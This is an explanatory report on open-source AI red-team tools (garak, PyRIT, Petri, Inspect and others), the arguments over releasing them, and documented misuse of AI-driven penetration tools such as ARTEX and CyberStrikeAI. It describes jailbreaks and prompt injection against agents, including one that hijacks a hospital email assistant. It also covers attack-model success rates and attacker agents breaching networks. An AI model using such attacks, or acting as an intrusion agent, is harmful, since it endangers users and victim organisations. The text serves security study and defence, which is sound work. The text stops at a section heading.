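# Open-source red-team tools for AI models: how to release, license and audit them

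## What AI red-team tools are and who decides on their release

An AI red-team tool is software that attacks an AI model, or an application built on one, to find its failures before malicious users do. The model or application under test, called the target, is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, or a product that relies on one. The term "red team" comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy.

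*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 United States executive order that defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition is still useful. Testers can write inputs and read the answers by hand, have templates or other models write the inputs, or write a first batch of attacks themselves and use software to generate more like them. Red-team tools automate some part of this work.

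Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. Jailbreaks usually come from the chatbot's own user, and prompt injections from someone else. The terms are used loosely, however. *AI security testing*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses "prompt injection" for both and calls the hidden kind "indirect prompt injection".

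Most of the open-source tools are recent. Microsoft released PyRIT, a Python toolkit for attacking generative AI, in February 2024. The consultancy Bishop Fox followed in September with Broken Hill, which automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's restrictions. In Dark Reading's report on that year's releases, *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity urged companies to use whatever tools existed, arguing that nobody yet knew how to build secure AI applications. Bargury was not a neutral source, because Zenity publishes such a tool itself.

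### One test from start to finish

The scanner garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains, illustrates the parts of a red-team tool. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a user starts a run by naming a target, which may be a model on a commercial service or on the user's own machine. The user may also pick probes, which are packaged tests that each send a known kind of attack to the target. One probe disguises instructions in unusual text encodings, another plants invisible characters, and a third checks whether a model that writes code invents software packages that do not exist. If the user picks no probes, garak runs them all.

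The probe sends its prompts, and by default garak collects ten answers to each, since the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or a model, then decides from each answer whether the attack succeeded. NVIDIA calls this judge a "detector". For a probe that tries to extract a secret, the judge can be a plain text search for the secret. Harmfulness is harder to judge by matching words, so OWASP advises using a generative model or a human reader. Tool makers mostly choose the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools among them used AI judges and none explicitly provided for human scoring. An audit of the tool would need to measure how often such judges err.

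What remains is counting. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a probe holds 84 prompts and collects ten answers to each, for a total of 840 attempts. If the judge counts 210 of them as successes, the success rate is 25%. That could be because 21 prompts work every time and the other 63 never do, or because every prompt works a quarter of the time. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it ten times would succeed at least once in 25% of cases in the first scenario and in about 94% in the second (1 − 0.75¹⁰, if the attempts are independent).

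An attack that the judge counts as a success does not by itself show that the target is unsafe. Under OWASP's procedure, testers also weigh how severe the outcome is in context. A chatbot that quotes a price may be harmless in one business but create a legal problem for a car dealer. Testers also send attacks through the whole application with its filters on, because an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product.

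Some tools replace the fixed list of prompts with a conversation. Petri, first developed by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses three models. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model reads a short scenario description, invents a user and a setting, and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns by default, going back to an earlier point when the target resists. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, giving reasons that cite particular messages. The package includes more than 170 scenarios. Petri is a borderline case of a red-team tool because several of the dimensions, such as flattery of the user, describe faults that can appear without an attacker.

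### The parts that can be released separately

A red-team tool has several components. Its maintainer, the person or body that decides what goes into it and when to release a version, can publish some components and withhold others. NVIDIA already keeps model files and large text collections outside garak's code repository, so separating them is not technically difficult.

The code that runs the tests connects to the target, sends inputs, collects answers and writes logs. On its own it contains no attack. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, is almost purely code of this kind. CSET describes it as a harness for which red teams must supply their own test data, although UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) also offers a separate collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations. Such code makes an attacker's work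 faster and more convenient, but a competent programmer could write a substitute.

Even a reader with no programming skill can use part of the attack library, the tool's collection of probes and attack texts, by pasting some of the texts into a chat window. The harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do is usually called its marginal risk. For much of garak's library this risk is probably small, since many of the probes repackage published research, and OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in their test set. The risk is likely to be larger for a new attack on a product that its developer has not yet repaired.

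Benchmark data is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. An attacker learns little from a list of requests that a model should refuse, as long as the list doesn't include answers. The bigger risk of publishing the questions is that developers will train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score will then no longer mean much.

A model trained to attack other models can write attacks that aren't on any list, so a developer who blocked every text in the library would still be exposed. Once others have downloaded the model, nobody can recall it. garak contains a modest example, a probe in which a retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reacts to the target's answers and tries to provoke toxic output. NVIDIA calls it a prototype. Broken Hill generates new attacks without a trained attacker. It alters a prompt piece by piece against a local copy of a model until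 the safeguards fail, and the resulting prompt can then work on other copies of that model. Petri's auditor is a general-purpose model that has been given instructions, so its maintainers have no specially trained attacker to withhold.

For a product in daily use, test results may be the most sensitive item on this list. garak writes a "hit log" of every attempt that exposed a weakness. Anyone who has that log and knows which product was tested can use the same attacks until the developer fixes the weaknesses. An attack success rate alone reveals far less, but it is also weaker evidence because, as CSET points out, a summary figure hides the differences between individual answers and leaves readers little to check it against.

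### Tools that test models and tools that attack computers

People discuss HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI alongside garak, but they are a different kind of software. Both are penetration-testing tools in which a language model chooses and runs conventional security programs, such as network scanners, against ordinary computer systems. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, but these tools work just as well without it.

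The two classes differ in their targets. PyRIT and Petri also use one model to attack, but they attack another model or an application built on one. A successful probe typically makes the system under test give a forbidden answer or take an unwanted action, while a successful penetration gives somebody access to a server. Both classes are dual-use, meaning useful for defence and attack, but reports of criminals using a penetration-testing tool are weak evidence about the danger of publishing a scanner like garak.

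AI red-team tools are often described in the same terms as conventional hacking tools, which makes the two harder to tell apart. NVIDIA likens garak to nmap and Metasploit, two standard programs for probing and breaking into networks, and Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, is advertised for AI "pentesting". The two kinds of tool also overlap somewhat when the target is an agent, a model that can act through other software. A prompt injection against an agent with access to email can lead to stolen data, much as a conventional break-in does, and OWASP recommends testing such systems with both kinds of method. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, combines the two by attacking agents and scanning the software around them for known security flaws.

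### The main model-testing tools in November 2026

For every tool except Petri, the table gives the licences and release dates listed in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which were taken from the code-hosting site GitHub on 9 November 2026. Petri's licence comes from The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, and its version comes from the package page of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* as of 30 May. There may well be a later version.

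| Tool | Main use | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning a model with ready-made probes | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Scripted attacks over several turns | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Testing applications during development | Promptfoo, part of OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |
| Inspect | General evaluation of models and agents | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288, 7 November 2026 |
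| Petri | Automated conversations that look for bad behaviour | Meridian Labs, with the UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 3.0.9 (on 30 May 2026) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Attacking agents and scanning their infrastructure | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 |

The tools' version numbers go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect 0.3.271 on 26 September and had reached 0.3.288 six weeks later. By early December, the package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT* showed version 1.2.1. The licences change less often. Of the ten open-source tools that Agent Security Index compares, five use Apache 2.0, four use MIT and one, promptmap, uses GPL 3.0. All three are open-source licences, so anyone may use, change and share the code for any purpose.

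CSET treats garak and Inspect as opposite types of tool, with garak convenient but tied to fixed data and Inspect flexible but laborious to use. This is broadly right but understates what garak can do. CSET thinks garak centres on prompt injection, but NVIDIA lists probes that go well beyond that threat and describes some of them as adaptive.

### Who holds which decision

To govern a tool is to hold some of the decisions about it: what goes in, who may have it and on what terms, and what happens after misuse. To release it is to make any part of it available to anybody outside the team that built it. A public repository is one way of doing so, and a copy for a chosen partner is another. The UK AI Security Institute had a pre-release version of Petri, and used it to test Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic opened the tool to everyone. An audit is an examination of the tool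 itself, of whether it measures what its makers claim and whether its code is safe to run. (Meridian Labs uses the same word for the tests that Petri runs on a model, which invites confusion.)

Several parties make these decisions. The author first decides whether to show the work to anyone, and a hobbyist can decide that alone. However, most of the tools in the table come from people with employers, and employment contracts commonly give the employer the rights in code written at work. The employer then approves publication, chooses the licence and controls the account used to release new versions. The employer can also change, as when OpenAI bought Promptfoo and undertook to continue the open-source project.

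A developer who releases a tool under an open licence permanently gives up part of this control. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 of Microsoft's PyRIT added attack techniques from NVIDIA's garak in July 2026. If NVIDIA deleted those probes from garak, Microsoft's versions and all private copies would remain.

Hosting platforms include GitHub for code, the Python Package Index (PyPI) for installable packages, and Hugging Face for models and data. They can take a tool down, but they do not normally vet it before it goes up. According to the notice on PyRIT's package page, PyPI is a place for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them", though its staff and outside researchers do their best to find and remove malicious ones. Removing a tool stops new downloads from that address but does not affect existing copies.

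The developer of the target model has little control over whether a red-team tool is released, but considerable control over whether people can use it. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. Such blocks can stop an honest researcher who tests a commercial model under her own name, but not someone who runs a downloadable model on a private machine.

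Legislators set the legal limits, such as whether making or possessing an attack tool is an offence and whether a tester who breaks a provider's terms also breaks the law. Governments can also influence red teaming without regulating the tools. The 2023 executive order, for example, asked NIST, the American standards agency, for guidelines on testing AI systems. Such guidelines leave the decision to publish a tool to its author and employer.

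## The arguments for and against open release

Computer security specialists argued over whether to publish attack tools long before language models existed. Most current positions on AI red-team tools go back to two disputes, one over the network scanner SATAN in 1995 and a later one over the break-in toolkit Metasploit.

### SATAN and Metasploit

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, examined computers over a network without breaking into them, listed their known security flaws and explained how to fix them. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who wrote it, called it a "two-edged sword" in *What SATAN Is* (1995), but argued that intruders already had more intrusive tools. Farmer and Venema also had such tools, but did not release them.

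The release drew fierce criticism. In *Call Me Irresponsible*, Erickson (1995) quoted a Defense Department security chief who compared it to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", and noted that Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, had fired him. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which issues computer security warnings, objected more carefully. It conceded that the flaws were not new, but said that an easy, widely available tool for finding them raised the threat to every site that had not fixed them. In *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, Brown (1995) reported that until then only dedicated network administrators had known where to look for such flaws.

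Within days of SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) mocked the panic over it in *Re: SATAN Attacks Everywhere*. He wrote that the hordes of attackers had not come and that crackers had their own tools anyway. He still disliked the release of a tool without any controls, and he restricted his own commercial scanner to particular networks. Klaus was selling a rival product, and a few days was too short a time to judge the release's effects.

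Metasploit went further than SATAN by including working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that he published the first version in 2003 with 11 exploits, and that people dismissed the second version as a toy for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's code. He replied in Infosecurity Magazine's *HD Moore, Chief Security Officer at Rapid7* that "the bad guys don't need Metasploit". In InformationWeek's *Q&A*, he argued that defenders did need it, because without exploit code an administrator has to trust blindly that a patch worked. In Linux.com's *Portrait*, Moore guessed that many system administrators thought him more useful to attackers, while nearly all penetration testers thought the opposite. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept it open. Professionals clearly found it useful,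 but intruders may have too.

### The case for publishing

Many companies run AI products without employing anyone who could attack them, and a free tool lets them run the tests themselves. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* makes a broader case for publishing the scanner and part of the attack library of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team. It argues that no team can solve the problem alone, and that locking the tools away would make 0DIN slightly stronger but leave the rest of the internet weaker. A critic could answer that companies without a red team need test results, which a testing service can supply without giving everybody the attack texts. Mozilla offers free assessments to help such companies. It also reserves nearly 500 probes that are not yet public for paying customers, so its own practice supports open release for only some of its attacks.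 But a company that uses a testing service has to trust an outside firm with a list of its security holes, and can test only what that firm chooses to test.

Public tools also let outsiders check what developers claim about their models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, complain that nobody can verify whether a developer has implemented its safety framework or whether the framework works. One reply is that selected outsiders can test a model without public tools. OpenAI gave CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, early access to ChatGPT Agent to look for vulnerabilities, but that access depended on OpenAI's consent. A university laboratory with a public tool needs only an account, at least until the provider blocks it.

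Nobody can properly check a reported attack success rate without the attacks and the judge that produced it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write attacks, tested it on goals that were not in its training data, and scored the results with garak's public detectors. The average success rate was about 29%, compared with 21% for the same model without the extra training. Because garak is public and the paper names the version used, other researchers can install the same judge and look for its mistakes. If researchers shared such material only on request, they would be choosing who may check their work.

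In their ethics statement, Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods carry dual-use risks, but believe that "on balance" access to the tools helps developers build less vulnerable systems. They offer no evidence about that balance, which depends largely on what attackers can already do.

Farmer, Klaus and Moore all thought that capible attackers had no need of published tools, and such attackers probably don't need published jailbreaks either. Underground markets already sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But the customers presumably pay because they cannot do the work themselves or would rather not, and a free tool could save them the money. The argument therefore holds for skilled attackers but does not address the CERT Coordination Center's worry about less skilled ones.

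Moore also published exploits because, he told The Decibel Podcast, spreading them as widely as possible was the only way to make software vendors take security seriously. Farmer's figures suggest that publicity has limits. Twenty months after SATAN's release, Farmer (1996), in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, reported on a scan of some 1,700 computers running the websites of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. Up to 65% of them had significant security problems. Many known holes were still open, but without a comparable figure from before 1995 we can't tell whether SATAN had reduced the number.

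Developers also repair flaws that nobody has published. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of attack that the company found with an early version of GPT-Red, its internal attack model. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are OpenAI's own. A developer with less money or less interest in security may still need public pressure to fix flaws.

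### The case for withholding

The AI-driven penetration-testing tool CyberStrikeAI packages more than 100 security programs. Researchers have linked it to an attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls. In CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026), David Shipley of Beauceron Security called the tool's open release "irresponsible" and compared the step up from earlier tools to going "from muskets to AK-47s". He also feared lawmakers would overreact and harm good-faith research. Defenders can reply that much of what such tools package was already available, but this does not really answer Shipley's objection, because a novice could not have combined the pieces.

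His objection is weaker against tools that test models, because pasting a jailbreak into a chat window already takes no skill, and a scanner like garak mainly adds speed.

A trained attack model replaces an attacker's skill more completely than other red-team tools do. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent attackers from using the malicious capabilities it trained into the model. Test results make this concern plausible. In a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, so a public release would have put products still running on those models at risk. But while OpenAI uses GPT-Red to harden its own models, other developers cannot use it on theirs, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. OpenAI also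 has a commercial interest in being the only company with such a tool, though its stated reason may still be valid.

One published attack may work on many models. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attack models against one target, tried them on others, and found that their success carried over, but unevenly. On goals familiar from training, it carried over less well to Google's Gemma 3 than to Alibaba's Qwen3, but this difference did not appear on new goals. When an attack works widely, many developers need to know about it. This favours coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers and allows time for a fix before publishing. Coordinated disclosure is harder to arrange for AI models than for ordinary software because the finder may not know which models are affected.

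Some of those models will never receive a fix because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. This matters much more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Anyone who holds the model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so they have little need of a jailbreak. But if a hospital runs a downloaded model as an email assistant, an attacker targeting the hospital cannot change the model itself. A published injection could keep working until the hospital replaces the model or adds protection around it.

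Publishing a test can also make it a less reliable measure of safety. Suppose 40 of a library's 100 public probes succeed against a model, as do 40 of 100 unpublished attacks of the same kinds. The developer then trains the model on the public probes, after which only 2 of them succeed, but 35 of the unpublished attacks still do. The public success rate has fallen by 95%, yet the model is hardly any safer. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that developers may over-optimise for fixed benchmarks in this way and gain a false sense of security. OpenAI reports that its latest models score close to the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, which could reflect either real robustness or prior exposure to the tests.

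Keeping the attacks private slows this loss but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI calculated GPT-Red's success rates in settings it had held out of training, but the model had already learned to resist this attacker, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would fare against a different one.

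Public probes still have some value after developers have trained on them, because they test whether a product withstands attacks that anyone can download. A small company needs to know if its chatbot fails these tests. But the probes are a poor basis for ranking models whose developers have all seen them.

### Weighing attackers' gains against defenders'

The balance between these arguments depends on what is released. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging individual cases. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Critics of the delay had borrowed arguments from the debate about disclosing software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these carried over to AI. Their framework covers only security and leaves out the general benefits of open science, so even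 a finding that release would clearly harm security is not enough to justify withholding something.

Two examples are a flaw in web server software that lets strangers read private files, and "Incremental Table Completion", a jailbreak that Mozilla published as a probe in 0DIN's library.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. Both are quite likely for software flaws and jailbreaks. New software flaws appear constantly and are usually easier to find than scientific discoveries, and anyone with access to a chatbot can look for jailbreaks. Researchers often also argue that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count this in favor of publishing, because every researcher could say it. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want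 the whole field to make.

The next step is to work out who could use the knowledge. Attackers have to find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A written description of the server flaw helps people who can turn it into a working exploit, and publishing the exploit itself extends the zone to near-beginners. With a jailbreak, there is hardly any gap between the description and the exploit, because the text is the attack and anyone who can copy it can use it.

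How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they would have known about the problem anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it spreads. For a flaw like the one in the server, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it on many machines. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that publishing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

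A fix for the jailbreak can spread even faster if the model runs on its developer's servers, because one change there reaches every user. But the fix is usually weaker. Retraining makes the attack less likely to succeed but may not remove the weakness. If it cuts the success rate from 95% to 5%, an attacker who can try 20 times still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the attempts are independent). Blocking the exact text is quick, but the attacker can reword it.

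The comparison also fails because the victims differ. A server's owner is harmed by the flaw and can install the patch. The user of a jailbroken model is often the attacker, and the victim may be a stranger who receives a convincing fraudulent message and has nothing to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Largely for this reason, they tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

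They were writing before ChatGPT existed, however, and their AI examples are mostly technologies for deceiving people. A prompt injection against a company's AI agent is more like the server flaw, because the company that would suffer can do something about it, for instance by limiting what the agent may read and send.

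## What is known about misuse of published tools

Attackers have used AI-driven penetration-testing tools in real break-ins, and security companies reported new cases several times a month in the autumn of 2026. The evidence varies greatly in strength. Sometimes it is only a claim on a criminal forum. Finding the tool running on a server is stronger evidence, but a researcher may be unable to tell whether a criminal or an honest tester operates it. Traces of the tool in a victim's network show real misuse, but the same attacker might have got in without it. The difference the tool made is the hardest thing to establish, and it is what a maintainer most needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

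### HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI

HexStrike AI connects language models to more than 150 security programs. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported posts about it on underground forums. According to the iTnews article *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the posters claimed to have used it against flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance, within hours of the flaws' disclosure. The posts show that criminals were interested in the tool, but they are poor evidence that an attack succeeded, because people on these forums exaggerate to impress others or to sell something. Better evidence came about a year later, when Google's threat researchers named HexStrike AI among the open-source tools that attackers had used in break-ins the researchers investigated.

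Amazon reported a campaign against more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries and shared an internet address connected with it. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, looked up the address in its scan data and found a server running a service that identified itself as CyberStrikeAI. According to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, traffic records also showed the server communicating with FortiGate devices.

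The traffic records tie the tool quite firmly to the attacker but less firmly to the break-ins, because they show which machines exchanged data but not what the data contained. The attacker may have used CyberStrikeAI to get into the firewalls, or only to find them before breaking in with other software. The records also don't show how many of the 600 devices the tool was used to find or break into.

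Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw 21 IP addresses running CyberStrikeAI, up from very few when the code appeared in November. It interpreted the increase as a sharp rise in operational use and expected Chinese-speaking attackers to adopt the tool widely. Sixteen of the 21 addresses were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, but legitimate testers of a tool by a Chinese-speaking developer would most likely be there too. The one address that Team Cymru linked to the firewall campaign was in Switzerland. There is little evidence of why people were running the tool at the other 20.

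In November, the security company Kaspersky described how attackers used CyberStrikeAI inside the networks of educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the attackers broke in by hand through a compromised database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a small program that took its commands from CyberStrikeAI, which ran on their own server. Within two minutes it had secured its foothold and surveyed the machine. Three to four days after installing the program, the attackers had compromised the accounts that administer the whole network. CyberStrikeAI thus did much of the work after the attackers had broken in without it.

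### ARTEX

The best-documented case is ARTEX, which a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published on 26 July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and some AI agents plan the steps. Other agents carry out those steps with ordinary hacking tools and record what they learn for the next round of planning. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator has to connect one.

Attackers were using ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing tool, by August. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that somebody had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. The tool's author denied involvement and withdrew the code, but GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 forks, or copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). In late November the company Infrawatch counted over 130 variants in circulation, according to Infosecurity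 Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

By November Microsoft had seen at least six groups add ARTEX to their tools, some of them working for the Chinese or North Korean state. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists them, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telecommunications companies. Adopting the tool does not mean that a group has successfully broken into a system with it. Microsoft also named Storm-3358, which attacks financial institutions, mainly in South-East Asia. According to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, Microsoft did not name the victims or give the number of successful intrusions in its earlier report on that group.

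Claims about ARTEX's victims have tended to grow stronger as others repeated them. In October the Chinese group Storm-0940 obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a company whose backup service connects to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft wrote that the group had used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in" to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer organisations). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) notes that the news outlet CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying "to reach" instead. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI said in a November alert about ARTEX that the compromise had given access to all 2,250.

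The security firm Huntress had a more informative count. By 17 October it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The final count may be higher. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers took anything, as Microsoft cautioned.

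Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to CrowdStrike. The company's report confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, but it told the press that about 140 had been victims. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that the 140 figure combines confirmed compromises with cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The figures are therefore consistent, but a reader who sees only "200 organisations" will get the wrong impression of how many were breached.

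Server counts are also easy to misread. The FBI cited more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 such machines on 4 November, but estimated that they represented about 815 separate installations. It warned that security researchers ran some of them. But a scan also misses installations behind a firewall, so the true number could be higher or lower than these figures.

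Some press reports are even less careful. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* dates ARTEX's appearance to the summer of 2025, a year too early. It also says that unidentified attackers who stole data from three American intelligence agencies "apparently" used the tool. Such a claim can't count as a known case until the victim or an investigator confirms it.

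Published tools are probably also overrepresented in the reports, at least relative to private ones, because investigators can miss private tools or fail to identify them. ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default, and it sends bursts of varied requests faster than any human could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that such tools in general "trade stealth for speed". CrowdStrike publishes lists of the names that ARTEX leaves in folders and commands. An attacker who writes a quieter tool and keeps it private is harder to notice, and a defender who does notice the attack has no name for the tool.

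### Whether the tools made the difference

ARTEX makes some attacks faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands typically manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The campaign Google studied most closely usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026).

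An attacker can run many commands without breaking into anything. Before the ConnectWise attack became public, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 automated password guesses against 327 accounts and got into none of them. The group succeeded with stolen ConnectWise credentials, which let it sign in without guessing. When Tom's Hardware reported the case, it was still unclear how the group had stolen them. The attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of "a script working from a target list". If so, an ordinary script could have done that part of the attack.

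Vapor Panda also relied on material it already had. Against a Greek government body, its operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, including authentication keys. The agent quickly used those keys to forge an administrator's pass and read mailboxes. The forgery depended on that old leak and, probably, on the victim's failure to replace its keys.

Google's investigators also saw the agents fail. Some cloud operations failed for lack of permissions, and security software stopped some attempts to move to other machines. In one case, several agents working towards the same goal may have overwritten each other's work. These ordinary obstacles suggest that basic precautions still stop many attacks by the current tools.

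Vapor Panda's attacks provide the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. CrowdStrike says the group has attacked organisations since 2021, but CrowdStrike had not seen it use an AI-driven attack tool before October 2026. The group then attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days and began attacking pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence targets. CrowdStrike concluded that ARTEX "likely enables a single operator" to attack more targets at once than they could manually, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

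The word "likely" is appropriate because the group may have received new orders or more staff at the same time, and because CrowdStrike could see this campaign unusually well, having recovered the agents' transcripts. The model matters as much as the tool. Vapor Panda mostly ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a group with the same model and a few weeks of programming time might have achieved much the same. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a published tool increased the scale of a competent group's attacks.

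The evidence about less skilled attackers is weaker, although a release is most likely to help them. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. But most of the users whom Microsoft and CrowdStrike have named are established groups, for which the tool mainly saves labour. Salt Typhoon, for example, had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, long before ARTEX existed.

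A better candidate is the South Korean case, in which the attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thought a single person in China was probably responsible, rather than a known state group. If that person was a beginner, ARTEX may have made the crime possible. But a lone attacker can be highly skilled, and CrowdStrike said this one had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Google's Rohit Nambiar described attackers using ARTEX as unsophisticated "skids" (script kiddies), which gives some support to the FBI's warning. Nobody seems to have tested that warning directly, for instance by giving beginners the same practice network with and without ARTEX.

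Attackers can also build their own tools. In the second quarter of 2026, one attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, write and run a credential-stealing campaign in less than six hours, compromising thousands of credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the case and reports that, as of September, Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous attack.

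Two months later, Google had found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compared web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it without human help. The server also held data stolen from victims and notes in Russian. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) also mentions a group linked to China that was building its own framework, probably for espionage. Keeping ARTEX unpublished would not have stopped attackers like these.

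However, building a framework takes time, and ARTEX probably saved its users some of it, since so many groups adopted it. A published tool can also be a starting point for a private one. From late August to early October, Google tracked an attacker who used a modified version of PentAGI, another open-source framework, to scan organisations in Asia, as Business Standard reported in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*.

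The cost of models also limits attackers. Google calls the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI. Some attackers get around it by theft. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems. The ARTEX framework is free, but the attackers still had to find a way to run it. In the most prominent campaign, they stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

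Together, these cases make it likely that publishing ARTEX led to more and faster attacks. They do not show how many victims would otherwise have been safe. They also leave out the benefits, which news reports rarely cover. For example, WorkOS, a software company that a researcher's ARTEX agent breached by accident, now uses ARTEX to test its own systems.

### How quickly attackers use published exploits

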